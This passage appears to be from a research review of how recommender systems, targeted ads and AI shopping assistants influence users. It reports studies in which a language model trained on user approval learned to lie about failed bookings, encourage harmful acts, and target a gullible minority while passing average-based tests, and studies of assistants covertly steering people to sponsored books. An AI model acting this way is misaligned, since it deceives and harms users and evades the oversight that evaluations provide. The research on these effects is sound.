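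The second term in each line describes the part of the visit after the reflective side has had enough. It adds to the number of items viewed and subtracts from their value. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results are:

| Probability that impulse continues the visit (p) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

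Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only how compulsive its content is, engagement is always highest at the point where the user gets zero net value. Engagement rises with compulsiveness up to that point, and beyond it the user quits altogether, which would puzzle a company that had seen only rising engagement.

The platform could also lengthen visits by improving its content. If it raised q from 0.8 to 0.833 and left p at 0, the user would again view six items, but the visit would be worth 6 instead of 4. The length of the visit alone doesn't show which change the platform has made. In practice, compulsive content may also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement and welfare rise together only up to a point.

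### Language models trained on users' approval

An AI assistant has more ways to influence people than a feed does, because it writes its own words. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The assistant began with ordinary safety training and behaved well in most test settings.

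The assistant's behaviour changed within a few rounds of training. When a ticket booking failed, simulated users gave bad ratings if the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal rewarded encouragement, and the assistant learned to encourage them. Those who were undecided about a harmful act gave higher ratings if they went ahead and enjoyed it, so the assistant learned not to mention the risks to them.

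The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to target them when the notes didn't describe them as gullible, so it must have used other cues.

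Such targeting is hard to detect with tests that average over all users. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, this text almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. However, written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how a model reaches its answer. Training also made larger models from another family, Gemma-2, behave more harmfully.

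In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later tested parts of this result with other models and with real people. They trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. Harmful content, such as false product claims or disinformation, became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. With one training method, disinformation in the posts of Alibaba's Qwen model rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the Llama model's sales misrepresentation rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. The two exceptions were Llama's social media posts, in which disinformation fell even though the audience liked them better. Human judges preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, but they weren't making real purchases.

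Companies have also optimised chatbots for real users' reactions. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the chatbot company Chai Research used signals from conversations to train a program that rejects replies likely to be unengaging. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased retention by more than 30%. These measures can't show whether people came to want different things or got a better chatbot.

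In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues found the largest increases in hearts in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where an assistant has the most opportunity to influence feelings. But the versions trained for hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations, because people often give a heart when saying goodbye. An assistant trained for approval may therefore flatter people, as ChatGPT did after an update in April 2025, without learning to keep them talking.

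### Proposed remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to penalise a recommender for changing its users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on past recommendations and choices to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They compared the predicted preferences with users' original preferences and with those they would develop under random recommendations. The further a recommender moved users from these, the lower it scored.

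The method was tested on simulated users who became more predictable when they held certain preferences. The table shows engagement under users' current preferences and how the chosen items would have scored under their original ones.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score under original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Planner | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Planner with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

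The unpenalised planner got the most engagement from items that its users would originally have disliked. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced the planner's engagement by 30%. The penalised planner got about 8% less engagement than the one-step recommender, so a company that doesn't yet use long-term planning would lose much less by adopting the penalised planner. The penalty also discourages changes that people might welcome, such as developing an interest in chess.

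Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between separate groups of users, so that no learner would benefit later from having changed a group. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in their simple games, but it didn't work well on the simulated news site.

A system could also judge every recommendation by what the user wanted at the start, but Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper shows that this can trap people in old preferences. In one of the paper's examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order some. An assistant that obeys her first instruction overrides what she wants now, while one that aims for her eventual satisfaction has a reason to soothe her worries about her health. The researchers compared eight possible objectives and found that each either rewarded unwanted influence in some cases or was too cautious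 to be useful. The most cautious objective allows a change only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all, and sometimes the system can meet that standard only by doing nothing.

For language models, Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data and using another model to filter out harmful conversations. The safety examples improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Filtering often helped, but in the booking setting, when it stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

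Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms collect evidence besides engagement to learn which kinds of content people value on reflection. In the video example, even an occasional survey could distinguish the feud from the chess. But surveys taken only after a user's preferences have shifted would miss some cases, because a user who has come to love the feud may report being satisfied.

### How far the simulations apply to real products

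These experiments are limited because the researchers wrote the rules by which their simulated users change. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shifts into their news simulation, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that they chose a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive to change users. The experiments show that training can find a way to change users that increases the system's reward, if one exists, but they can't show that real users' preferences are as easy to change.

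How far ahead a system must plan to benefit from changing the user depends on how strong the effect is. If each narrow session in the video example had a 1% chance of drawing the user in, instead of 20%, narrow content would earn about 8.9 over 20 sessions, less than the 10 from varied content. Over 100 sessions, narrow content would earn about 58 and varied content 50, so a system would have to plan over many more than 20 sessions to gain from the shift.

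Many real products don't optimise that far ahead. Feeds commonly rank posts by the predicted response to each one, and Han and colleagues warn that long-term outcomes such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts. When Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. Elaborate strategies like the three-stage political one are therefore less likely in current assistants. Simple manipulation is still a concern, because even with a horizon of one or two steps, their assistant learned to lie and to target susceptible users.

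Users can also leave. If every narrow session in the original video example carried a 5% risk that the user would quit for good, the total for narrow content would fall from 15.5 to about 9.5, and varied content would earn more. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online posts, found that some users who noticed flattery stopped chatting with AI and used it only for practical tasks. But people who post about flattery have already noticed it, so their posts don't show how many users miss it. A system that targets a susceptible minority may also lose very few of its other users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people quit only after the platform has used up all the value of their visits.

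### What would confirm the mechanism

A company could test for preference shifts by randomly assigning users to its normal system or to a version that considers only the next response. After several months, it would show both groups the same randomly chosen items for a few weeks. If people from the first group still chose differently, their preferences or habits would have changed, since both groups had the same options. Ordinary A/B tests, such as Chai's and Meta's, compare people while they are using different versions, so they can't show whether behaviour differs because the users have changed or because the products are different.

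Such a difference would show that the system changes people, but not that it learned to do so because training rewarded the change. Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a way to test this. They define a system as exploiting its influence if it makes recommendations that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. A company could approximate that world by training a second copy of the system on simulated users, based on its own records, whose preferences the recommendations can't change. The strongest evidence would be if the original system, unlike the copy, made recommendations that lose engagement now, go mainly to the people they are most likely to change, and are followed by higher engagement later.

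With AI assistants, researchers also need to separate attempts at manipulation from successful ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this in experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and what changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour, including decisions with real stakes. Running such a test before and after a company trains its assistant on engagement would show whether the training made manipulation more frequent, more effective or both. Researchers would have to break down the results by type of user, since an average could hide an effect on 2% of users.

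## Experiments on feeds and targeted advertising

Researchers have tested the effects of feeds by switching off a platform's ranking, reordering posts with browser software and paying users to use the platform less. These experiments directly test claims about influence and habit because they compare people who got a certain feed with similar people who didn't. Most of them measure time spent or political attitudes. Purchases matter most to the claim that platforms steer users for commercial ends, but researchers have measured them mainly in experiments on advertising.

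### Does ranking make people stay longer?

During the 2020 US election, Meta let academic researchers replace the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that this substantially reduced the time users spent on both platforms over three months. The reason is less clear, because the change also affected what users saw. Good posts were harder to find, and users saw more material from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, though less uncivil language on Facebook. Some may have scrolled less because the ranking no longer held their attention, and others because the feed had become worse.

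In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. For them, switching to the ranked feed raised self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD), enough to lift an average user above roughly 56% of the comparison group. Of those who switched, 82% said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who were used to the ranked feed, switching it off lowered engagement by only 0.06 SD, which could be chance.

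Even a small change to a ranking can alter how much people use a product. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign to get users to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed, for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, and total use rose by 2.18% during the campaign week. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

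The researchers think that the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to discover that they liked them. The campaign revealed this taste, and the recommender then supplied more celebrity content. On this account, the system found an existing preference rather than creating one. The lasting rise in use isn't good evidence of a habit either, because the feeds had also changed. The result does show that a recommender can learn how to keep someone watching from their response to a plea to stop.

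Ranking for engagement doesn't always produce the most engagement, however. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternative feeds for Facebook, Reddit and X on 9,386 Americans over six months, using a browser extension for desktop computers. Participants saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, which favoured material such as constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, or news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 on X. A platform might therefore be able to drop some of its most divisive content without losing its audience. The experiment didn't cover phones, where most people use social media, so the effect on a company that changed its whole service could be different.

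### Habit and self-control

People can spend more time on a better feed without regretting it. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020 to test whether people use social media more than they want to. They define addiction as a combination of habit and self-control problems, meaning that people use something more than they would have chosen in advance.

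An app on participants' phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. The group reduced its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. This is good evidence of habit, since neither group was being paid by then and nobody had altered the apps for only one group.

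To measure self-control, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits that would block an app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. The limits were optional, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who were happy with their use would have little reason to pay for a tool that blocks their apps.

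Allcott and colleagues used an economic model to combine the two results. They estimated that without self-control problems people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a fall of 31%. This is more than twice the 22 minutes measured because using the apps less today also reduces the desire to use them later. About 34% of the original reduction remained in the first three weeks after the payments, and 21% in the next three. If the remainder kept shrinking at that rate, each minute cut in one period would save about 0.9 more minutes in total over all later periods. By this rough calculation, a lasting cut of 22 minutes would grow to about 42, not far from the model's 48.

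The same reasoning exposes a weakness in the 31% estimate. If habit works this way, the effect of the time limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it declined slightly. Participants may have lost some motivation, as Allcott and colleagues suggest. Still, the experiment measured a 16% reduction, and the rest of the 31% depends on the model's assumptions. The researchers also guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, and they expect that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

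Individuals differ widely from this average. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They put the average loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. Other estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a product and still be better off having it. The payments also improved well-being by a small amount (0.09 SD), mainly because people concentrated better, but had no clear effect on happiness, depression or anxiety.

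These participants mostly noticed their habits, although critics who emphasise habit often assume that people don't. They correctly predicted that cutting down for three weeks would reduce their later use, and they underestimated their future use by only about 4%. Yet they hardly acted on this knowledge, so awareness alone seems to be weak protection. People who knew that payments for using the apps less were coming could have made the reduction easier by starting early, but they cut down early much less than the model predicts for someone who takes habit fully into account.

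The experiment doesn't show how much of the habit comes from engagement optimisation, because it varied payments and limits, not ranking. The six apps included web browsers, and people also stay up too late reading novels, which involve no algorithmic ranking. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short-video feeds had spread across most platforms, so a repeat with today's feeds could find a stronger habit.

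### What users say they want

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform can lengthen visits while making them less worthwhile. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for a similar gap between engagement and satisfaction on Twitter. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, with no label showing which feed each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

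The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24 SD). Users liked the ranked selection slightly better overall (by 0.06 SD), but they valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so for politics at least, the ranking gained attention with tweets that users valued less.

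Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences has limits. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt each feed from the ten tweets the user had rated highest, anger and hostility fell, mostly because the new feeds contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The researchers also had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, far fewer than a platform has.

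An eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election found a similar pattern (Northwestern University, 2026). Engagement-based feeds increased political content and moral outrage. Chronological feeds and feeds designed to limit extreme content exposed people to less of both and still gave them a good experience.

Users can change what a feed recommends, but it takes effort. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), an audit of TikTok, found that marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to reduce unwanted content. But TikTok puts the option where users are unlikely to look for it, and once the test accounts stopped objecting to a topic, it often came to dominate their feeds again. Someone who wants to avoid gambling videos, for instance, may have to keep rejecting them.

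### Do feeds change political beliefs?

In the first famous experiment on the effects of a feed, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from the feeds of about 689,000 people for one week in January 2012. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The effect was only about 0.02 standard deviations, and a change in wording may not reflect a change in mood. The experiment is remembered mainly for the dispute over consent. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as agreement to take part, and the journal later published a statement of concern about whether participants had given informed consent and could opt out.

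Later experiments asked participants for consent and measured their attitudes directly. Several used a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a political party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarisation is the gap between people's feelings towards their own side and towards the other. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023), part of the 2020 research with Meta, reduced how much content people saw from sources that shared their politics. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) was carried out without X's cooperation. It used a browser extension with a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and moved them down the feed or added more of them.

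| Experiment | Participants | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users | Ranking switched off | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users | Like-minded content cut by about a third | Period around the 2020 election | None detected on eight measures |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 X users | Hostile political posts moved down | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
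| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 X users | Hostile political posts added | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 X users | Ranking switched on | 7 weeks | Views on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 X users | Ranking switched off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X | Constructive posts or reliable news promoted | 6 months | Affective polarisation 0.027 SD lower |

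The results differ partly because the researchers changed different things. Switching to a chronological feed changes many kinds of content at once, and the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased political content. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how much people saw of the posts they expected to polarise them, cutting exposure by 91% in the group that saw fewer. This narrower change gave them a better chance of finding an effect, but it is weaker evidence of what a platform's ranking does as a whole.

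The effect of switching feeds also depends on which feed a user had before. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking promoted political activists and led people to follow conservative ones. A user who follows an activist after seeing a post in the ranked feed will still see that activist's posts if researchers switch her to the chronological feed. In the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had been exposed to the ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't.

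This could explain why switching off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on attitudes, since those users had already spent years with it. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much they value control, so switching the ranking on might have had a smaller or larger effect on people who had never made that choice.

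Longer experiments give attitudes more time to change, yet the clearest effect on feelings towards the other party came after only a week, in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. They surveyed people the day after it ended, so the effect may not have lasted. Reducing hostile posts also made users less angry and sad while they were scrolling, but the researchers found no difference in the survey afterwards. Stray and colleagues' much longer experiment gives better evidence of a lasting effect. That effect was smaller, equivalent to 1.5 degrees on the gap between feelings towards the two parties, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

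Some attitudes are easier to change than others. X's ranking shifted views about the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but it had no detectable effect on which party people supported or on affective polarisation. This may be because people hold opinions about recent news less firmly than party loyalties that go back decades. None of these experiments could measure the effect of changing a platform's ranking for everyone, which would give politicians and other creators a reason to post differently.

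The evidence that ranking influences users is stronger for time spent than for beliefs. Ranking increased use on Facebook, Instagram and X, and companies routinely find such gains in their own tests. Its effects on beliefs are usually small and depend on the platform, the content and what people had seen before. There is strong evidence that social media as a whole is habit-forming, but nobody has shown how much of the habit ranking causes. A platform can still profit from ranking without changing users' opinions, because it can show them more advertisements when they spend more time there.

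### What targeted advertising does to purchases

It is hard for advertisers to measure how many people bought something because of an advertisement. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Randall Lewis and Justin Rao examined 25 large experiments by American retailers and brokerages. People's spending varies so much that the effect of an advertisement is hard to detect. For the typical experiment, the range of plausible returns on advertising spending was more than 100 percentage points wide.

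An invented example shows why it is hard to measure whether an advertisement makes money. Customers spend an average of $10 each at a shop during a campaign, but most spend nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation is $100. The advertisement costs 20 cents per person and the shop keeps half of each sale as profit, so it breaks even if the advertisement raises average spending by 40 cents. If the shop shows the advertisement to a million people and withholds it from another million, the margin of error on the difference in average spending is about 28 cents in either direction. Even if the shop measures a 40-cent rise, the true result could be anything from a 70% loss to a 70% gain on the cost of the advertising.

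This uncertainty supports Doctorow's suspicion of the industry's sales claims, but it doesn't show that advertising fails, because an effect that is hard to measure can still be profitable.

The best-known evidence for psychological targeting comes from Sandra Matz and colleagues, who in 2017 reported on three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used the pages people had "liked" as clues to personality. One campaign showed women advertisements for a beauty retailer, with one version designed for those likely to be extraverted and another for those likely to be introverted. Across the campaigns, advertisements that matched people's personalities produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. Purchases were still rare. The beauty campaign led to 390 among about 3.1 million people, or about one for every 8,000.

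Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook hadn't assigned the advertisements at random. Within each audience, its software is designed to show an advertisement to the people most likely to respond. The lively version of a beauty advertisement might therefore have reached keener shoppers than the quiet version. The difference in sales would then partly reflect who saw each version rather than how well it suited their personality. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation didn't explain their results. Their findings remain suggestive, but an experiment that assigned people to versions at random would be much more convincing.

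A stronger test used ordinary behavioural data rather than personality. In research released in 2022, Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, studied more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. They compared people who could see an advertisement with people from whom Meta had randomly withheld it, so they could count only the customers the advertisement had won. The typical cost of winning a customer was about $44. Without data from other websites and apps to target the advertisements, it would have risen to about $60, or 37% more.

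This is the clearest evidence that collecting more personal data increases a company's commercial influence. The effect is large enough to show that targeting works, but too small to suggest mind control. The evidence doesn't show how the data help. They may allow advertisers to exploit people's weaknesses, or they may simply identify people who would want the product if they knew about it.

Advertising seems to have less effect on settled political views than on purchases. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports another experiment from the 2020 research with Meta. The experiment removed political advertisements from people's feeds before the election, and Stray and colleagues list it among the studies that found no effect on political attitudes. Academics, not Meta, had the final say over the paper's text.

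Feeds can also target people with promotions that the law doesn't count as advertisements. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, set up three pairs of TikTok accounts, each with a child and an adult who had the same interests. Over ten days, TikTok showed the accounts 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained some form of advertising. The child accounts saw few advertisements that companies had paid TikTok to show, and these weren't matched to their interests, which complies with the EU's Digital Services Act. But promotions by influencers and brands were matched to the children's interests, five to eight times more strongly than paid advertisements were matched to the adults'. The match was strongest where the creator hadn't disclosed the promotion.

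TikTok may have shown these children promotional videos without trying to advertise to them, because a recommender that shows fitness videos to someone who likes fitness will also pick up videos that promote protein powder. The result for the child is much the same, but a ban that applies only when the platform is paid won't prevent it. The audit measured what TikTok showed the accounts, so it can't establish whether real children buy more as a result.

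In research first released in 2022, Eduardo Schnadower Mustri, Idris Adjerid and Alessandro Acquisti tested whether people benefit from buying products they see in targeted advertisements. They compared products from advertisements targeted at their participants with similar products from ordinary search results. The advertised products cost roughly 10% more on average and were more than twice as likely to come from sellers with poor ratings. Participants found them more relevant than products chosen at random, so the targeting worked in the sense companies usually mean.

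These results count against Zuckerberg's defence that people benefit from relevant advertisements. An advertisement can reach someone who wants running shoes but send them to a worse shop than they would have found with a short search. The comparison doesn't include the value of the time people save, or of products they would never have thought to look for. But a buyer who pays $110 for shoes available elsewhere for $100 loses $10, even if they already wanted shoes before seeing the advertisement.

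## Experiments on assistants that recommend products

A company can instruct an AI assistant to favour certain products, and researchers can give an assistant the same instructions and count how many people follow its advice. These experiments test commercial influence more directly than most experiments on feeds, because they measure which products people choose and sometimes how much they spend.

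### Choosing a book with an assistant's help

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports a January 2024 experiment in which 528 people in the United Kingdom chose between two Haruki Murakami novels with similar prices and ratings. Participants first spent ten minutes questioning a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to favour one of the books subtly and without lying. When it favoured *Norwegian Wood*, 70% of participants chose that book, compared with 34% when it favoured *Kafka on the Shore*. Assuming the steering put nobody off the favoured book, about 36% of participants would have chosen whichever book the assistant favoured.

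The purchase was hypothetical, though, and few people have a strong preference between two unfamiliar novels by the same author. Two years later, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested newer models in a more realistic shop. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks and asked each to choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40. After the experiment, the researchers found that they couldn't deliver the books, so they paid participants the price instead.

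Software randomly chose one in five of the displayed books to be sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. One group used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other groups talked to an assistant that found five books at a time and showed them in a row users could swipe through. Each person's assistant ran on one of five leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

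For one chat group, the assistant placed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For the other three, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these groups received no warning, and another received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels. For the last group, the researchers also told the assistant to hide what it was doing.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book instead of taking $1 | Kept it after learning which books were sponsored |
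|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Placing sponsored books in a chat rather than in search results did not by itself lead people to choose them significantly more often. Sponsored choices were 4.4 percentage points more common in the chat, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points fewer to 13 points more. The experiment gives no good evidence that talking to an assistant in itself makes people easier to steer, though a moderate effect is still possible.

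The instruction to persuade had a much larger effect, raising the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2% with the same models and layout. Assuming it deterred no one who would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, it changed the choices of about 47% of the others (34.4 ÷ 73.2). Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

The researchers classified the models' persuasion tactics in each conversation. The models almost always praised sponsored books more enthusiastically, and their descriptions of these books were 67 words longer on average. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes far more often. But the best predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and flat, unappealing descriptions of them. In an invented example, a model might call a sponsored thriller a perfect match for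 a fan of Scottish crime novels and describe another thriller only as "a police novel set in Glasgow".

These are correlations, because the models chose their tactics in response to each reader. They still matter for regulation, because a ban on false advertising would miss much of this persuasion. Outright false claims about sponsored books were rare, and a model can steer a reader without making any.

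When the models had to hide their intent, they used most of these tactics less, and sponsored choices fell by about a third, to 40.7%. That was still 14 percentage points higher than in the group with neutral descriptions.

### Did people want the books they chose?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. In each group, 61% to 70% took the dollar, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models genuinely convinced people, since those who had only given in to pressure would have traded away their books more often.

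The result also shows how little most people cared about the choice. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the researchers offered $2. Persuading someone to switch between books they value at less than $2 is probably much easier than persuading them to buy a different laptop. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, people had no particular reason to regret choosing one, unless the model had steered them away from a book they would have liked much more.

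The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and 3 points in the neutral chat group. It fell by about 1 point in the search group, which could be chance. In the group with persuasion but no warning, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, while five people switched the other way. Most were content with a choice they now knew the assistant had promoted, but a company that steered its customers this way would still annoy some who found out.

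### Noticing the steering

Salvi and colleagues also asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column combines the two answers, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

| Group | Noticed bias or promotion | Share of the books they named that were sponsored | Overall detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
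| Chat, sponsored books first | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Most people didn't notice the persuasion, but those who did could usually say which books the assistant had promoted. In the first two groups, about one person in ten suspected bias, but their guesses about which books the assistant favoured were not very accurate. This suggests that about one person in ten will suspect bias in almost any system. The share who noticed hidden persuasion was not significantly higher.

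Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance. The plausible range is from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so labels may have a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm. The researchers also tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two groups could have differed in other ways.

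Only 40% of the labelled group reported noticing promotion, which is odd because the researchers had warned all of them about it. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the assistant's arguments. Some may also have thought the question meant bias other than the promotion they already knew about.

In the earlier experiment by Werner and colleagues, 61% of participants realised that the assistant was trying to influence them. Detection was easier there because participants had only two books to compare, could earn a bonus for answering correctly, and knew from the start that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Even so, 39% missed the steering. The direction of the steering still shifted choices by 30 points among those who noticed it, compared with 45 points among those who didn't.

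Labels can also affect how much people trust an assistant. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and wove advertisements into its answers. A language model inferred each user's interests, demographics and personality from the chat, and the system used this profile to help select a product. The researchers gave 179 people a version with no advertisements, unlabelled ones or labelled ones. Even with labels, 49% of participants noticed no advertisements.

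Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. Those who saw labelled advertisements found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. When Tang and colleagues disclosed the advertising, participants called it manipulative. A company that labels advertisements inside answers may therefore lose trust that a competitor that hides them keeps, at least until users find out.

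Very few participants clicked on the label for more information, but several asked the chatbot about the advertisements or how the service made money. An assistant that answered such questions truthfully might inform more people than a small notice in the corner of the screen. Tang and colleagues measured what people thought of the chatbot's answers, so their results don't show whether anyone would have bought the advertised products.

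### Paying more for no better quality

Steering does more obvious harm when the favoured product costs more or is worse. In an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Zac and Gal describe an experiment in which 265 people each received €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep the change. One group used ordinary online search. The other three used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive items within their budget.

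People who used an assistant spent more than those who used search. The increase was largest with the customised ChatGPT, at just over €1, or about 7% of the budget. The items people bought with an assistant did not have better Amazon ratings, but ratings are a rough measure of quality, and with only about 66 people in each group the experiment could have missed a small improvement. People using assistants also found the task harder and reported less trust than those using search, so greater trust in the advice can't explain the extra spending.

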